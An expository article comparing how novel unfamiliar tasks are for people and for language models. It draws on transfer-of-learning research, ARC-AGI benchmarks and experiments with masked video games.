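# How novel is a novel task for people and for language models?

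## What makes a task new, and to whom

Task novelty is the degree to which a task differs from what a learner already knows. Psychologists have studied it since the early twentieth century through *transfer*, the effect of earlier learning on how well or how fast a learner does a different task. AI researchers began studying it to find out whether a program can handle situations outside its training. The two lines of research now overlap in the study of large language models, which developers train first to predict what comes next in vast amounts of text and then on tasks. Researchers give such a model and a group of people the same unfamiliar game, measure how quickly each gets through it, and treat the result as a comparison of their ability to learn. The comparison is valid only if the game is about as unfamiliar to the model as it is to the people.

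A task that is new to one learner is often familiar to another, because novelty depends on the learner's history as well as the task. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) calls novelty "an agent-specific concept." A card game that one family made up and never wrote down is familiar to the family but new to every language model. A forgotten text adventure from the 1980s, with a full walkthrough online, may be new to nearly everyone alive but familiar to the model.

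A learner's *prior knowledge* is everything it brings to a task before its first attempt, whether innate, learned or built in by a designer. *Experience* is the acquired part of that: a person's life and practice, or a model's training data and training tasks. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, turned the relation between task and experience into a definition. They keep a record $E_t$ of every state of the world that an agent has met up to time $t$. They then choose a function $D_T$ that measures how dissimilar two states are for the purposes of a task $T$, and a threshold $\delta$ below which two states count as the same. In the simplest case, a state $w$ is new if

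$$\min_{w' \in E_t} D_T(w, w') > \delta,$$

that is, if even the closest thing in the record differs from it by more than the threshold. The record lists what the agent met, whether or not it remembers any of it, so a game that someone played at seven and has since forgotten is not new to them on this definition, however new it feels. And because $D_T$ depends on what matters for the task, two researchers can disagree about whether a game is new without either having made a mistake.

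A task can also differ greatly from what an agent expects with little effect on its performance. Boult and colleagues tried their definition on CartPole, a standard simulation in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They took an agent tuned to one set of physical constants, put it in worlds with other constants, and measured the error in its predictions of the next moment. The error grew steadily as the pushing force moved further from the value the agent assumed, but the agent kept balancing the pole almost as well until the push became too weak to counter gravity or so strong that it threw the pole over at once. Between those extremes, the worlds were new to the agent by prediction error but not by performance, so a single figure for novelty may not capture both.

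### A grid game with no instructions

An invented game makes the relation easier to see. The screen shows a grid of coloured cells. A white cell moves when the player presses one of four arrow keys. There is a grey block, a dark barrier across a corridor, and a green cell at the corridor's far end. When the white cell pushes the grey block, the barrier goes down, and when the white cell reaches the green one, the level ends. The player gets no rules and has to find all of this out by acting. (The games of ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 test for people and machines, work in a similar spirit.)

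Very little in this task is new to an adult who plays video games. Such a player expects to control one figure and to find some objects that move when pushed, has opened hundreds of doors with switches, and assumes that a lone bright cell behind an obstacle is the goal. The new part is that the block itself is the switch. In many games a block has to end up on a marked plate, so an experienced player could waste moves looking for the plate. That would be *negative transfer*, in which an old habit or expectation hurts performance because it is wrong in the new task.

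An adult who has never played also has to learn the conventions, such as that the keys move the white cell, that a level has a goal, and that touching one thing can affect another at a distance. This player still has *core knowledge*, the understanding of objects, agents, number and space that humans develop early. For example, the player knows that solid things block the way and that things stay where one leaves them.

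A language model has probably seen descriptions of thousands of block-pushing games, along with their source code and players' advice on how to beat them, but the form in which it receives a game may be new. A model plays through a *harness*, the software that sends it observations, keeps its notes or history and passes its actions to the game. If the harness sends the grid as rows of digits, the model has to work out that the 5s represent a block before it can use anything it has learned about blocks.

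The last player is a program that starts from random settings and learns only from this game. Nearly everything is new to it, including the fact that pressing the same key again does the same thing. It still doesn't learn from nothing, because somebody designed it. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), an account of a competition on coloured-grid puzzles, describes a real case, a tiny network called CompressARC. It has no training before the test and fits itself to one puzzle at a time, yet it solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in the first ARC-AGI set. It starts each puzzle with no experience but some prior knowledge, because its designer built certain symmetries into the network and chose to have it look for the shortest description of each puzzle.

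### Four kinds of novelty

When a player finishes the first level of the grid game and starts another, how much of what they learned still applies depends on what the designer changed.

The mildest change is a new instance of known rules, where the corridor runs the other way and the block starts in a different corner. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) calls handling such changes local generalization, or robustness. He criticizes CoinRun and Obstacle Tower, two benchmarks that test game-playing programs on unseen levels, because they test only this kind of generalization. Their new levels are fresh samples from a distribution the program was trained on.

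A designer can also make a task new by combining rules the player already knows in a way that no earlier solution fits. In the second level, for example, the player might learn that stepping on a blue cell swaps the white cell with the nearest block. In the third level, the block sits in a closed room, and the player has to swap into the room and then find a way to push from inside.

New rules make a game more novel still. For example, the barrier might now drop only after the player has stood on every cell of one row. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, want tests of learning to start at this level of novelty. They reserve the term "novel game" for games whose rules, mechanics, object properties or goals are hidden, changing or unknown at the start, which excludes unseen instances and altered parameters of a familiar game.

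Finally, there are rules that contradict expectation, such as a block that moves towards whoever pushes it. Sternberg and Gastel (1989), in *If dancers ate their shoes*, studied a verbal version of this. They gave 60 Yale undergraduates 216 reasoning problems, half of them preceded by a statement, true or false, that the students had to accept as true. For example, students told that the hand is the organ of hearing had to complete "eye is to blindness as hand is to …" with "deafening". False statements slowed students down, which Sternberg and Gastel attributed to the work of temporarily overriding what one knows. In two of the three problem types, students took longer with a false statement when they needed it for the answer than when it was irrelevant, but took longer with a true statement when it was irrelevant. So at least in those problems, reasoning from a false premise slowed students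 more than reading it and setting it aside.

Which of the four kinds a game belongs to also depends on the player. The grid game's first level is a new combination for the adult who plays video games and mostly new rules for the one who doesn't. A game can contradict a player's expectations only if the player has some. *AI Autonomy* (2022) separates absolute novelty, something the agent has never seen before, from contextual novelty or surprise, an event the agent had reason to think improbable in that setting. A program with no past can't be surprised in this way. If the left and right arrow keys are swapped, both adults will stumble, while the program that starts from random settings will learn the swapped keys exactly as fast as it would have learned the normal ones. A test full of worlds that break ordinary physics therefore keeps people from using some of their prior knowledge, which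 is no loss to a machine that never had it. Ying and colleagues note, however, that people adapt to such worlds quite effectively.

### New to the system, or new to its developer as well

A task can be new to a program but familiar to its developer. Chollet distinguishes system-centric generalization, the ability to handle situations that the system has not met, from developer-aware generalization, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met. If a programmer has played the grid game and writes in the line "push grey things first", the program can win on its first attempt because the programmer has already solved the game. Chollet's historical example is ANALOGY, a program from the 1960s that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Its creator knew the puzzles and had worked out their abstract form himself. For people, evolution plays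 roughly the role of the developer, and Chollet credits humans with developer-aware generalization because they handle situations that none of their ancestors faced.

A harness can contain a developer's knowledge in the same way. Chollet and colleagues report that in late 2025 a harness from the company Poetiq raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles from 31% to 54%. They describe the harnesses they had seen up to then as domain-specific. It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the developers' understanding of the puzzles, because the cost per puzzle also rose from $0.81 to $31, and the extra computation must account for some of the improvement.

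The distinction is harder to apply to language models, because no developer has read all of the training data. A game can be new to everyone who built the model and still appear in that data. *Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close relatives of them, in a model's training data, and the usual defence is to keep the test secret. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 puzzles that the organisers never release and another 120 that they call semi-private, because these have already passed through AI companies' servers and could have leaked. Secrecy can't keep the general type of puzzle new, though. The winning team in the 2025 competition relied heavily on synthetic training data and scored 24% on the fully private set, where each puzzle was new to the system but the general type was familiar to both the system and its developers.

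### Why a useful test is only partly new

Psychologists who worked on intelligence came to favour test tasks that are partly familiar to the learner over tasks that are entirely new. The Norwegian psychologist Kjell Raaheim, whose 1974 work Sternberg and Gastel cite, argued that a situation becomes a problem when a person finds it familiar except for a few elements that don't fit, and stops being one when the person can recognise no familiar pattern. Sternberg and Gastel proposed that tasks with "intermediate amounts of novelty" may be good measures of intelligence.

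The reason is clearest at the far extreme, where a player has no idea what anything on the screen might be. Suppose the shortest way through the grid game takes twelve key presses and only one sequence of twelve works. Four keys give $4^{12}$ sequences, about 16.8 million, and the player can only try them blindly, so the test would measure patience or computing power. Succeeding wouldn't teach the player much either. Ying and colleagues describe learning in Bayesian terms, where the credence a learner gives to a set of rules $\Omega_1$ after seeing evidence $e$ is proportional to $P(e \mid \Omega_1)\,P(\Omega_1 \mid \Omega_2)$, and $\Omega_2$ stands for more abstract knowledge about how worlds tend to work. Say the barrier drops as the white cell pushes the block. A person concludes at once that the push did it. But "the barrier drops at the ninth key press" and "the barrier drops when white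 enters the third column" may fit the evidence equally well, and only the second factor, which depends on abstract knowledge, makes them less likely than the push. Without that knowledge, the learner has no grounds for preferring any of the three.

When a test's tasks closely resemble ones the learner has already seen, the test measures what the learner has stored. Chollet argues that unlimited prior knowledge or training data lets an experimenter bring a system to any level of skill, and that this skill is then no evidence of how well the system generalizes. Even what he calls extreme generalization, the most demanding level on his scale that people reach, involves tasks that share abstract features with earlier ones.

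The evidence that partly new tasks make good tests is fairly good but indirect. Sternberg (2005), in *The Theory of Successful Intelligence*, reviews experiments in which 80 people reasoned about invented concepts, such as objects that are "grue" (green until the year 2000 and blue afterwards) or inhabitants of the planet Kyron who are born old and die young. Results on these tasks correlated more strongly with conventional tests when those tests were more novel, and the time people took to switch between ordinary and invented colour words indicated especially well how they coped with novelty. That suggests a distinct ability that familiar test items largely fail to measure. Beckmann, Birney and Sternberg (2024), in *A Novel Approach to Measuring an Old Construct*, still found the usual tests of fluid intelligence insufficient for measuring it, and tried two replacements on 307 students.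 These correlations can't show how much novelty is best, though, and since novelty is relative, that amount will differ from person to person. Sternberg (2021), in *Adaptive Intelligence*, defines intelligence itself as an interaction of person, task and situation.

### From novelty to comparison

If every usable test overlaps with the learner's past, comparing two learners means asking what each brings to the task from past experience. That will include facts and habits, and either can help or hurt performance.

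Judging a task's novelty also requires asking how far the task lies from what each learner knows, on some stated measure. This is the *transfer distance*. Psychologists have long distinguished *near transfer*, to a task much like the one learned, from *far transfer*, to a task that differs from it in content or setting. Perkins and Salomon (1992), in *Transfer of Learning*, warn that these notions are intuitive and have no strict metric behind them. A *disguised task*, which changes the names, appearance or story but keeps the underlying structure, is hard to classify. For example, the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between pegs, has a version in which three monsters pass crystal globes to one another under equivalent rules. The two puzzles are almost identical in structure but look nothing alike, and Perkins and Salomon could not say whether going from one to the other is near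 or far transfer. Chollet's proposed measure of distance uses the length of computer programs.

Unequal distances affect the comparison between people and models. Researchers score a model against a *human baseline*, meaning the human score together with the rule for computing it, and the choice of rule can change the result. Chollet and colleagues kept a puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 if at least two of the two to ten people who tried it solved it, so a puzzle that eight people in ten failed could still count as solvable by humans. Games allow a finer score, *action efficiency*, which is how few moves a player needs to finish a level relative to a human baseline. Suppose the adult who plays video games finishes the grid game in 15 moves, the adult who doesn't in 40, and a language model in 60. On a simple ratio of moves, the model is 25% as efficient as a human if the first adult sets the baseline,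 and 67% as efficient if the second does.

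## How people carry learning from one task to another

In the grid game example, experience with video games saved 25 moves. Psychologists have disagreed for more than a century about what people carry over from old tasks to new ones, and the answer affects which tasks count as close to a person's past. If people carry over only particular facts and habits, a new game is close to their past to the extent that it draws on the same ones as earlier games. If they also carry over abstract principles or a general skill at learning, a game that looks like nothing they have played may still be close.

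### Identical elements

Around 1900, many educators believed in formal discipline, the idea that studying Latin and other difficult subjects develops general skills of learning and attention. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested this idea with tasks that were easy to score. Five people practised marking every word that contained both an *e* and an *s* until they had improved considerably. Before and after practising, they also marked words with other pairs of letters, misspelled words, and every A on a sheet of 500 jumbled capitals.

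Much of the improvement did not carry over. Accuracy rose most for the pairs *s* and *p* and *e* and *r*, each of which shares a letter with the practised pair, and then only on pages in the same style as the practice pages. Speed carried over better, perhaps because any search through print uses the same habits of eye movement. But some of the extra speed did not come from the training, since eight other people who took three of the tests twice without practising in between were also 5% to 14% quicker the second time. In another experiment, one person practised marking English verbs for about 250 minutes, and their time fell by 30% and their errors by half. When they then marked other parts of speech, their time fell by only 3% and their errors rose from 15 to 50.

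Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice probably spreads only where two tasks have identical elements. An element could be an idea or something as small as an eye movement. They trained six people to judge the areas of paper rectangles, letting them check the true area after every guess, and then retested them on triangles, circles and irregular figures of similar sizes. Two got worse at these, three cut their average error by between 17% and 30%, and one cut it by 81%. That person had noticed a tendency to guess too low and had formed the habit of correcting for it. The correction works for circles as well as rectangles, so Thorndike and Woodworth counted it as an element the two tasks shared.

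A later case shows that even an exceptional skill can be narrow. The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) describes a college student who practised memorising strings of digits for over a year and went from recalling about seven digits to more than seventy. The student knew many running times and had learned to read the digits as race results, so that 3591 became a mile in 3 minutes 59.1 seconds. When given letters instead of digits, the student recalled only about seven.

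But identical elements in the tasks alone can't fully explain transfer. In a 1908 report, Charles Judd described two groups of children who threw darts at a target under twelve inches of water. One group had heard an explanation of refraction, which makes the target appear to be somewhere it isn't. Both groups did equally well at that depth, but when the target was moved to a depth of four inches, the children who knew about refraction did much better. The two groups had practised the same task and then faced the same new one, so any difference in transfer had to come from what the children understood. One can keep the theory by counting the principle of refraction as an element too, just as Thorndike and Woodworth did with the habit of correcting low guesses. But unless researchers have some way to list the elements before seeing the results, the theory will fit any result.

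### Having knowledge and noticing that it applies

Judd's children heard the principle explained in connection with the task they were doing. People find it harder to use a principle they have met in a story about something else. Gick and Holyoak studied this in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), using a problem devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays harm neither. One solution, which Gick and Holyoak focused on, is to send weak rays from several directions at once, so that their effects add up at the tumour.

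Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined, and small groups can pass safely but a whole army would set off the mines. The general therefore splits the army into small groups, which march in along different roads and arrive together. The army corresponds to the rays and the fortress to the tumour, but the two situations look nothing alike.

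Across three of the experiments, students found the solution at very different rates:

| What the students had read | Hint to use it | Found the solution |
|---|---|---|
| No story | – | 8% |
| The fortress story, still in front of them | Yes | 76% |
| The fortress story and two irrelevant ones, memorised | No | 20% |
| The fortress story and two irrelevant ones, memorised | Yes | 92% |
| The fortress story alone, memorised | Not yet | 43% |
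| The same students as in the row above | Yes | 76% in total |

Students learned from the hint only that an earlier story might help. Those who had memorised three stories weren't told which one was relevant, or how an army resembles a ray. Students with and without the hint remembered the fortress story about equally well, recalling on average 32 and 34 of its 43 statements. Yet 12 of the 15 without the hint said they hadn't thought of using any of the stories, and Gick and Holyoak thought that probably only one of the three who found the solution had got it from the fortress story. So most of these students probably had the knowledge they needed and could have applied it, but failed because they didn't notice that it was relevant.

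The comparison between 20% and 92% comes from only 27 students, but the experiment with a single story supports it, and Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* repeated the basic experiment and again found that the hint helped significantly. It is less clear how well the rates apply outside the laboratory. Gick and Holyoak point out that learning a story by heart may lead people to store its wording in too much detail, which would obscure the general idea and make the analogy unusually hard to notice. On the other hand, a student who has the hint and three stories can try each in turn, which somebody with decades of memories can't do.

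People often failed to notice that the story was relevant even when they already had the problem in mind. In one condition, 20 students worked on the tumour problem for ten minutes, memorised the fortress story, and then returned to the problem. Two solved it before they saw the story, and only seven of the other 18 solved it before they received the hint.

A story also helps more when more of it corresponds to the new problem. Gick and Holyoak wrote a second version in which the general splits the army in the same way, but to put on a parade that the whole country can see. With the hint, 49% of students who read about the parade solved the tumour problem, compared with 76% of those who read about the attack.

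*Disguised tasks* are therefore newer in practice than the learner's past experience would suggest. Gick and Holyoak's students remembered the fortress story, but without a hint most of them found the tumour problem about as hard as if they had never read it. In the grid game, telling a player to "think of games with switches" teaches no new rule but could remove much of the difficulty. *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, distinguishes between recognising that earlier knowledge is relevant, recalling it and applying it, and notes that experts are better at recognising relevance. They tend to sort problems by underlying principle, while novices sort them by surface features.

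### Learning how to learn

Harry Harlow's 1949 experiment with monkeys suggests that a learner can also carry over a way of learning. Medin (1972) reviews it and the studies that followed in *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys*. In each problem, a monkey chooses between two objects, one of which earns a reward. The same object earns the reward for a few trials, whichever side it is on, and then the experimenter brings out a new pair. The monkey has to guess the first time it sees each pair, so it has a 50% chance of being right however many pairs it has seen before. Its second choice shows whether it learned from the first.

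Harlow's monkeys worked through 344 such problems. They chose correctly on 52% of second trials in the first 8 problems, hardly better than guessing, and on over 90% in the last 112. Harlow called this change the formation of a learning set. The same rule works for every pair of objects: to stay with the first object if it brought a reward and otherwise to switch. Knowledge of the old objects could not have helped the monkeys choose between two new ones.

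The monkeys may not have learned such an abstract rule. Medin argues for a simpler explanation, that their expectations of reward generalised from the objects of one problem to those of the next. On either view, the variety of the training seems to matter. In one study, monkeys given 2,000 trials on only six problems did no better on new problems than monkeys without that training. In another, monkeys trained on ten new problems a day went on to do better with new objects than monkeys trained on three new problems and seven repeats. However, five monkeys did very well after training with just four objects in every possible combination, which is some evidence that much variety isn't needed.

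A learning set can speed up later learning even when it gives no immediate advantage. Medin describes a study in which three monkeys solved 168 problems about colour and then moved on to problems about form. At first their second choices were at chance again, but they formed the new learning set faster than they had formed the one for colour. Testing only their early performance on the form problems would have missed this transfer.

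### When experience gets in the way

The standard demonstration of *negative transfer* comes from Abraham Luchins's water-jar problems, in which people measure out an amount of water with three jars. In one problem the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 once and 3 twice. The National Research Council describes an experiment in which one group solved five problems in a row that could all be solved this way. The group then faced problems such as jars of 23, 49 and 3 with a target of 20. The long method still works here ($49-23-3-3=20$), but so does $23-3$.

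All of the adults who had skipped the five practice problems used the short solution, while 74% of those who had done them used the long one. Among children, 72% used the long method after practice and 1% used it without practice. The harm from practice was extra steps, which *action efficiency* would measure in a game. A researcher who only counted correct answers would have missed it, because all of the adults solved the problems and the practised children failed slightly less often than the others (4% against 10%).

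More practice made matters worse when Crooks and McNeil varied the number of practice problems from none to 40, with flexibility falling steadily as the number rose. Analogies can mislead in a similar way. Some of Gick and Holyoak's students had to solve the fortress problem themselves, and many suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road. Of these students, 42% went on to propose spreading the rays out over time, against 14% of the others. That idea doesn't work, because the rays still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally. (The students had instructions to write down everything they thought of, so they may not all have believed in it.)

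### Whether far transfer happens

The psychologist Douglas Detterman argued in 1993 that transfer of any kind is rare. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* (Schwartz, Bransford and Sears, 2005) quotes passages in which he maintains that most studies fail to find it and that the rest find it only "by the most generous of criteria". He defines transfer strictly, as the degree to which a person repeats a behaviour in a new situation. By that standard, Gick and Holyoak's 92% looks like weak evidence because the experimenter prompted the students to make the connection, and the 20% is the relevant figure.

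Since then, the largest body of evidence has come from cognitive training, in which people practise something demanding in the hope of raising their general mental ability. Researchers usually train working memory, the capacity to hold and use information over a few seconds, but they have also tried chess, music and video games. The best studies compare the trained group with an active control group, which spends the time on another activity. Without one, researchers can't tell whether people improved simply because they expected to.

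Sala, Aksayli and colleagues combined the meta-analyses on these programmes in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019). Training working memory improved performance on other memory tests, which is *near transfer*. Effects on distant abilities such as reasoning and language were small or nil. When Sala and colleagues controlled for placebo effects and for journals' preference for positive results, the average effect on these abilities was zero, meaning that the trained groups did no better than the controls. Beyond chance, the effect also didn't vary between programmes or age groups, so there is no sign that chess works better than music, for example, or that children benefit more than adults.

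Other meta-analyses found similar results for working memory training. Aksayli, Sala and Gobet (2019), in *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed*, reviewed 50 studies of one commercial programme and found near-zero effects on abilities unlike those it trains. *Working memory training in typically developing children*, which covers 2,375 participants, reports essentially no effect on intelligence or schoolwork, especially in studies with active controls. The children improved more on memory tests that closely resembled the training, as Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected.

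Sala and colleagues attribute the large benefits reported in early studies to small samples. The typical study had about 20 people per group, which gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is as large as 0.8 or 0.9 standard deviations. To have the same chance of detecting a more realistic effect of 0.3, a study would need about 175 people per group. A significant effect in a small study is therefore likely to be a fluke or an overestimate.

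Music is the most contested case. Sala and Gobet concluded in 2020 that musical training had no effect on cognition in studies with active controls or random assignment. *Near and far transfer*, a reply that reanalyzes their data, reports a significant effect. According to the reply, Sala and Gobet had left out near-transfer results for the musical training groups but not for the active control groups. The disagreement is partly about which tests count as near transfer, and there is no agreed measure of the distance between tasks to settle this.

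There is strong evidence that training in one activity doesn't raise general ability by any useful amount. Sala and colleagues call this lack of generalisation "an invariant of human cognition", which is more than these studies can support. The studies test whether practising chess improves general reasoning, but not whether someone who has met switches and doors in one game will use that knowledge in another, or how decades of varied experience affect a person's ability to learn something new.

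### Preparation for future learning

In 1999, John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz responded to pessimism about transfer by arguing that most studies of it measure the wrong thing. As Schwartz and colleagues restate the argument, the usual test is "sequestered problem solving", in which a person works alone on a new problem with no sources to consult and no chance to try an idea and revise it. Bransford and Schwartz propose measuring "preparation for future learning" instead, meaning how well earlier experience equips someone to learn the new task when they have something to learn from.

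Their best-known illustration is an experiment by Kay Burgess, who asked fifth-graders and college students to plan how to increase the number of bald eagles in their state. Both groups produced unworkable plans, and the college students' answers were better only in grammar and punctuation. Burgess then asked what they would like to know to do better. The fifth-graders asked what eagles eat and what trees they live in, while the college students asked what kind of ecosystem supports eagles and what had caused the decline.

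On its own, this is weak evidence. Burgess didn't measure whether the college students went on to learn faster, and they differed from ten-year-olds in many ways besides schooling. The National Research Council describes an experiment that gives better evidence because it gave students something to learn. One group of college students compared simplified data from memory experiments and then heard a lecture on the theory behind them. A second group read and summarised a text before the same lecture, and a third spent twice as long on the data but had no lecture. When all three groups had to predict the results of a new study, the first did much better than the other two. Working with the data had prepared those students to learn from the lecture, and a test without the lecture would not have shown this benefit.

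The same pattern appears in practical skills. Schwartz and colleagues note that people who switch to a new word processor often do worse at first because of their old habits, and benefit from their experience only after some practice. Thorndike and Woodworth had acknowledged in 1901 that they measured only how well people performed on the second task, and that training might have helped people improve at it faster even where it didn't make them better at the start.

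This argument answers Detterman more fully than it answers Sala and colleagues. Researchers will find more transfer if they count faster learning as well as the repetition of an old behaviour. But the zero effects on reasoning and language remain. To overturn them, somebody would have to show that people with cognitive training learn new material faster than an active control group.

### Why people can learn unfamiliar games in minutes

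*Far transfer* is hard to find in the laboratory, yet people learn unfamiliar games within minutes. The most likely explanation is that these games are closer to past experience than they look. An experienced player has seen nearly all the parts of the grid game before, so learning it involves, in Thorndike and Woodworth's terms, a lot of near transfer at once.

Games are easier than the laboratory tests in two other ways. Players more easily notice which of their knowledge applies, because a barrier across a corridor looks enough like a door to remind them of doors, whereas nothing about a tumour reminds people of a fortress. Players can also try something, see what happens and try again, which a sequestered test doesn't allow.

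The explanation is circular, however, if the only evidence that a game is close to someone's experience is that they learn it quickly. To test it, researchers need to choose a measure of closeness before anyone plays, perhaps one based on Barnett and Ceci's dimensions of transfer or Singley and Anderson's count of shared rules. They could then keep a game's rules but replace its familiar appearance, as Rachit Dubey and colleagues did with a platform game, and see whether people learn more slowly. They could also reverse the game's conventions. If players rely on specific things they have learned, experienced players should be hindered more than beginners, like the people who had practiced the water jar problems. If experienced players are just faster learners in general, there is no particular reason to expect this difference.

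Comparing people who play games with people who don't can't settle this question, because quicker learners may choose to play games. A better experiment would take adults who have never played games and randomly assign them to practise for the same number of hours. One group would play games with blocks and switches, another would play a wide variety of games with neither, and a control group would do something unrelated. All three groups would then play the grid game, and the researchers would count moves on the later levels as well as the first, in case the benefit appears only after players have had something to learn from. If shared elements explain the speed, the group that practised with blocks and switches should save the most moves compared with the controls, and the group that played varied games should save few. If the varied games help nearly as much, the players have probably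 acquired something like Harlow's learning set. If neither group beats the controls, people probably learn such games quickly by using what they acquired in ordinary life.

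## What people bring to a game they have never played

If people learn new games quickly because they recognise the parts, the same game should take them longer when they can't recognise any of them. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* with a small platform game. The player crosses platforms and climbs ladders to collect a key and take it to a door. Landing on a spike, touching an angry pink creature or falling off the bottom restarts the game. Players knew in advance only that they should use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible.

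Dubey and colleagues then made nine more versions. Six changed only what the screen looked like, and three changed the ladders, the direction of gravity or the controls. They recruited 120 people online for each version, and nobody played more than one. In the averages below, an *affordance* is something an object visibly lets a person do, as a ladder lets one climb.

| Version of the game | Minutes | Deaths | Different states visited |
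|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Meaning hidden (objects and ladders appear as plain blocks) | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Meaning reversed (coins and ice cream replace the creature and spikes, fire replaces ladders) | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Objects hidden (plain blocks again, but among decoy blocks all along the platforms) | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| Affordances hidden (empty space looks much like platforms and ladders) | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
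| Similarity removed (affordances hidden, and no two platforms or ladders look alike) | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Ladders that need alternating left and right presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Screen rotated, so that things fall sideways | about 3 | more than original | more than original |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 | more than original | more than original |
| Objects, meaning, affordances and similarity all hidden | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

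In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When plain blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first, so people had evidently been using the pictures to work out the goal. Players took 1.8 minutes longer when the pictures' meanings were reversed than when they were hidden. This is *negative transfer*, because players did worse with misleading pictures than with uninformative ones.

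Dubey and colleagues also built a tiny game in which negative transfer is easier to see. It contains a robot, a princess and some hidden rewards. All thirty people who played assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Which knowledge mattered most

Dubey and colleagues conclude that general assumptions matter more than specific knowledge about keys or ladders. They rank the assumption that visibly distinct things are worth investigating as the most important, followed by the assumption that things that look alike behave alike.

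The times support this ranking less firmly than they seem to, because the masks build on one another. The version that hides the objects also hides their meaning, and the version without similarity also hides affordances. A fairer measure of each mask is how much it increases the time over the version it builds on. Hiding the objects adds 3.4 minutes, removing similarity 2.9, hiding affordances 2.9 and hiding meaning 2.5. The order is roughly the same, but the gaps are small. The order reverses in proportional terms, since hiding meaning or affordances multiplies the time by about 2.5, whereas the other two masks multiply it by less than 2. So the experiment gives good evidence that all four kinds of knowledge help, but much weaker evidence about which helps most.

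The masks also slowed people more in combination than their separate effects would suggest. Adding the four separate delays to the original time gives 13.5 minutes, but people took 20 with all four masks in place, perhaps because players who lose one kind of clue normally fall back on another. Even 20 minutes may be too low, because the time limit was 30 minutes and many people gave up before finishing, although Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

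Dubey and colleagues compared people with a program that uses *reinforcement learning*, which means it learns by trial and error to earn more reward. The full game was too large for such programs at the time, so the program played a smaller one. Hiding meaning, objects or affordances did not significantly change how many actions it needed, but removing similarity nearly doubled the number. They attribute this to the program's convolutional neural network, which processes every part of the screen in the same way and so has a built-in assumption about similarity. The program had no experience of ladders or keys, but it did have this *prior knowledge*, and it needed more actions when that knowledge no longer applied.

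### What masking does besides removing knowledge

Some of the rise from 1.8 to 20 minutes may come from the masked screen itself rather than from the loss of prior knowledge. A screen full of unrelated textures is hard to take in and remember, and it might slow down even a player who knew what everything was. Many players of the fully masked version remarked that they could solve it only by memorising it. Attributing the whole rise to transfer, which would make transfer about nine tenths of people's speed in the original game, may therefore overstate its role.

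Dubey and colleagues ran the program on the masked versions because they saw this problem. Its steady performance suggests that most of the masks didn't make the game harder to learn for a player without human knowledge, but it can't show that the masked screens are equally easy for people to see. A program that practises for millions of moves doesn't have to remember where the safe platforms were a minute ago in the way a person does.

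A separate experiment gives more direct evidence. In *Human-level but not human-like*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues found that people solved a game that showed only their own position much faster than one whose scrambled textures blocked their visual prior knowledge. Players couldn't recognise a ladder in either game. If the games were otherwise alike, lost knowledge alone should have made both groups about equally slow. Some of the delay must therefore come from the textures themselves, either because they clutter the screen or because people read meanings into them and follow false leads.

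An experimenter could separate these effects by giving some players of the masked game a legend that explains every texture. These players would have the missing knowledge but the same cluttered screen, so any remaining slowness would be due to the clutter.

The fully masked game also introduces an error in the opposite direction, because it doesn't remove all prior knowledge. Objects still fall, the left key still moves the figure left, and players still expect a game to have a goal. Dubey and colleagues made a harsher version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and they struggled to finish it themselves even though they had played hundreds of rounds of an earlier version. Twenty minutes therefore overstates how much losing visual knowledge slows players, but it isn't how long a person with no prior knowledge would take.

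People still learn far more efficiently than the program when familiar cues are hidden. In the smaller game, 40 people needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal pictures, and another 40 needed about 6,500 when the pictures gave no clue to what things were or how they could be used. The program needed about 4 million either way. The remaining advantage, a factor of about 600, must come from other prior knowledge or from a better way of learning.

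Knowing what the objects are doesn't help in every game, either. In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues blurred the animals in *Frostbite*, an Atari game with ice floes, igloos, birds and fish, so that players could tell only that something was there. The 63 people who played the blurred version averaged 417 points on their first attempt, against 356 for the 71 who played the normal one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both averages are imprecise, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. But there is good reason to expect little effect, because a bird in a game might be food or an enemy, and in *Frostbite* it pushes the player about, which real birds don't do. A key beside a locked door is a far better clue. The floes and igloos also stayed recognisable, so players could still see where to stand.

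People played *Frostbite* much better when they had information about how it works. Those who read the original manual before playing scored 1,848, and those who watched a competent player for a minute and a half scored 1,144. Tsividis and colleagues infer that people learn such a game by building a model of its rules, since a manual explains the rules but doesn't list moves to copy.

### A program with human assumptions built in

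People learn Atari games very fast. Tsividis and colleagues gave people four Atari games they had not played before, and their scores passed those of random play within the first minute. In three of the games, people took less than 15 minutes to match a professional tester who had practised for two hours. In all four, they took only a few minutes to beat the scores that Double DQN, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, reached after 115 hours of play. The network eventually plays two of the four games better than people do, so a choice of games that favoured people can't explain the difference in speed.

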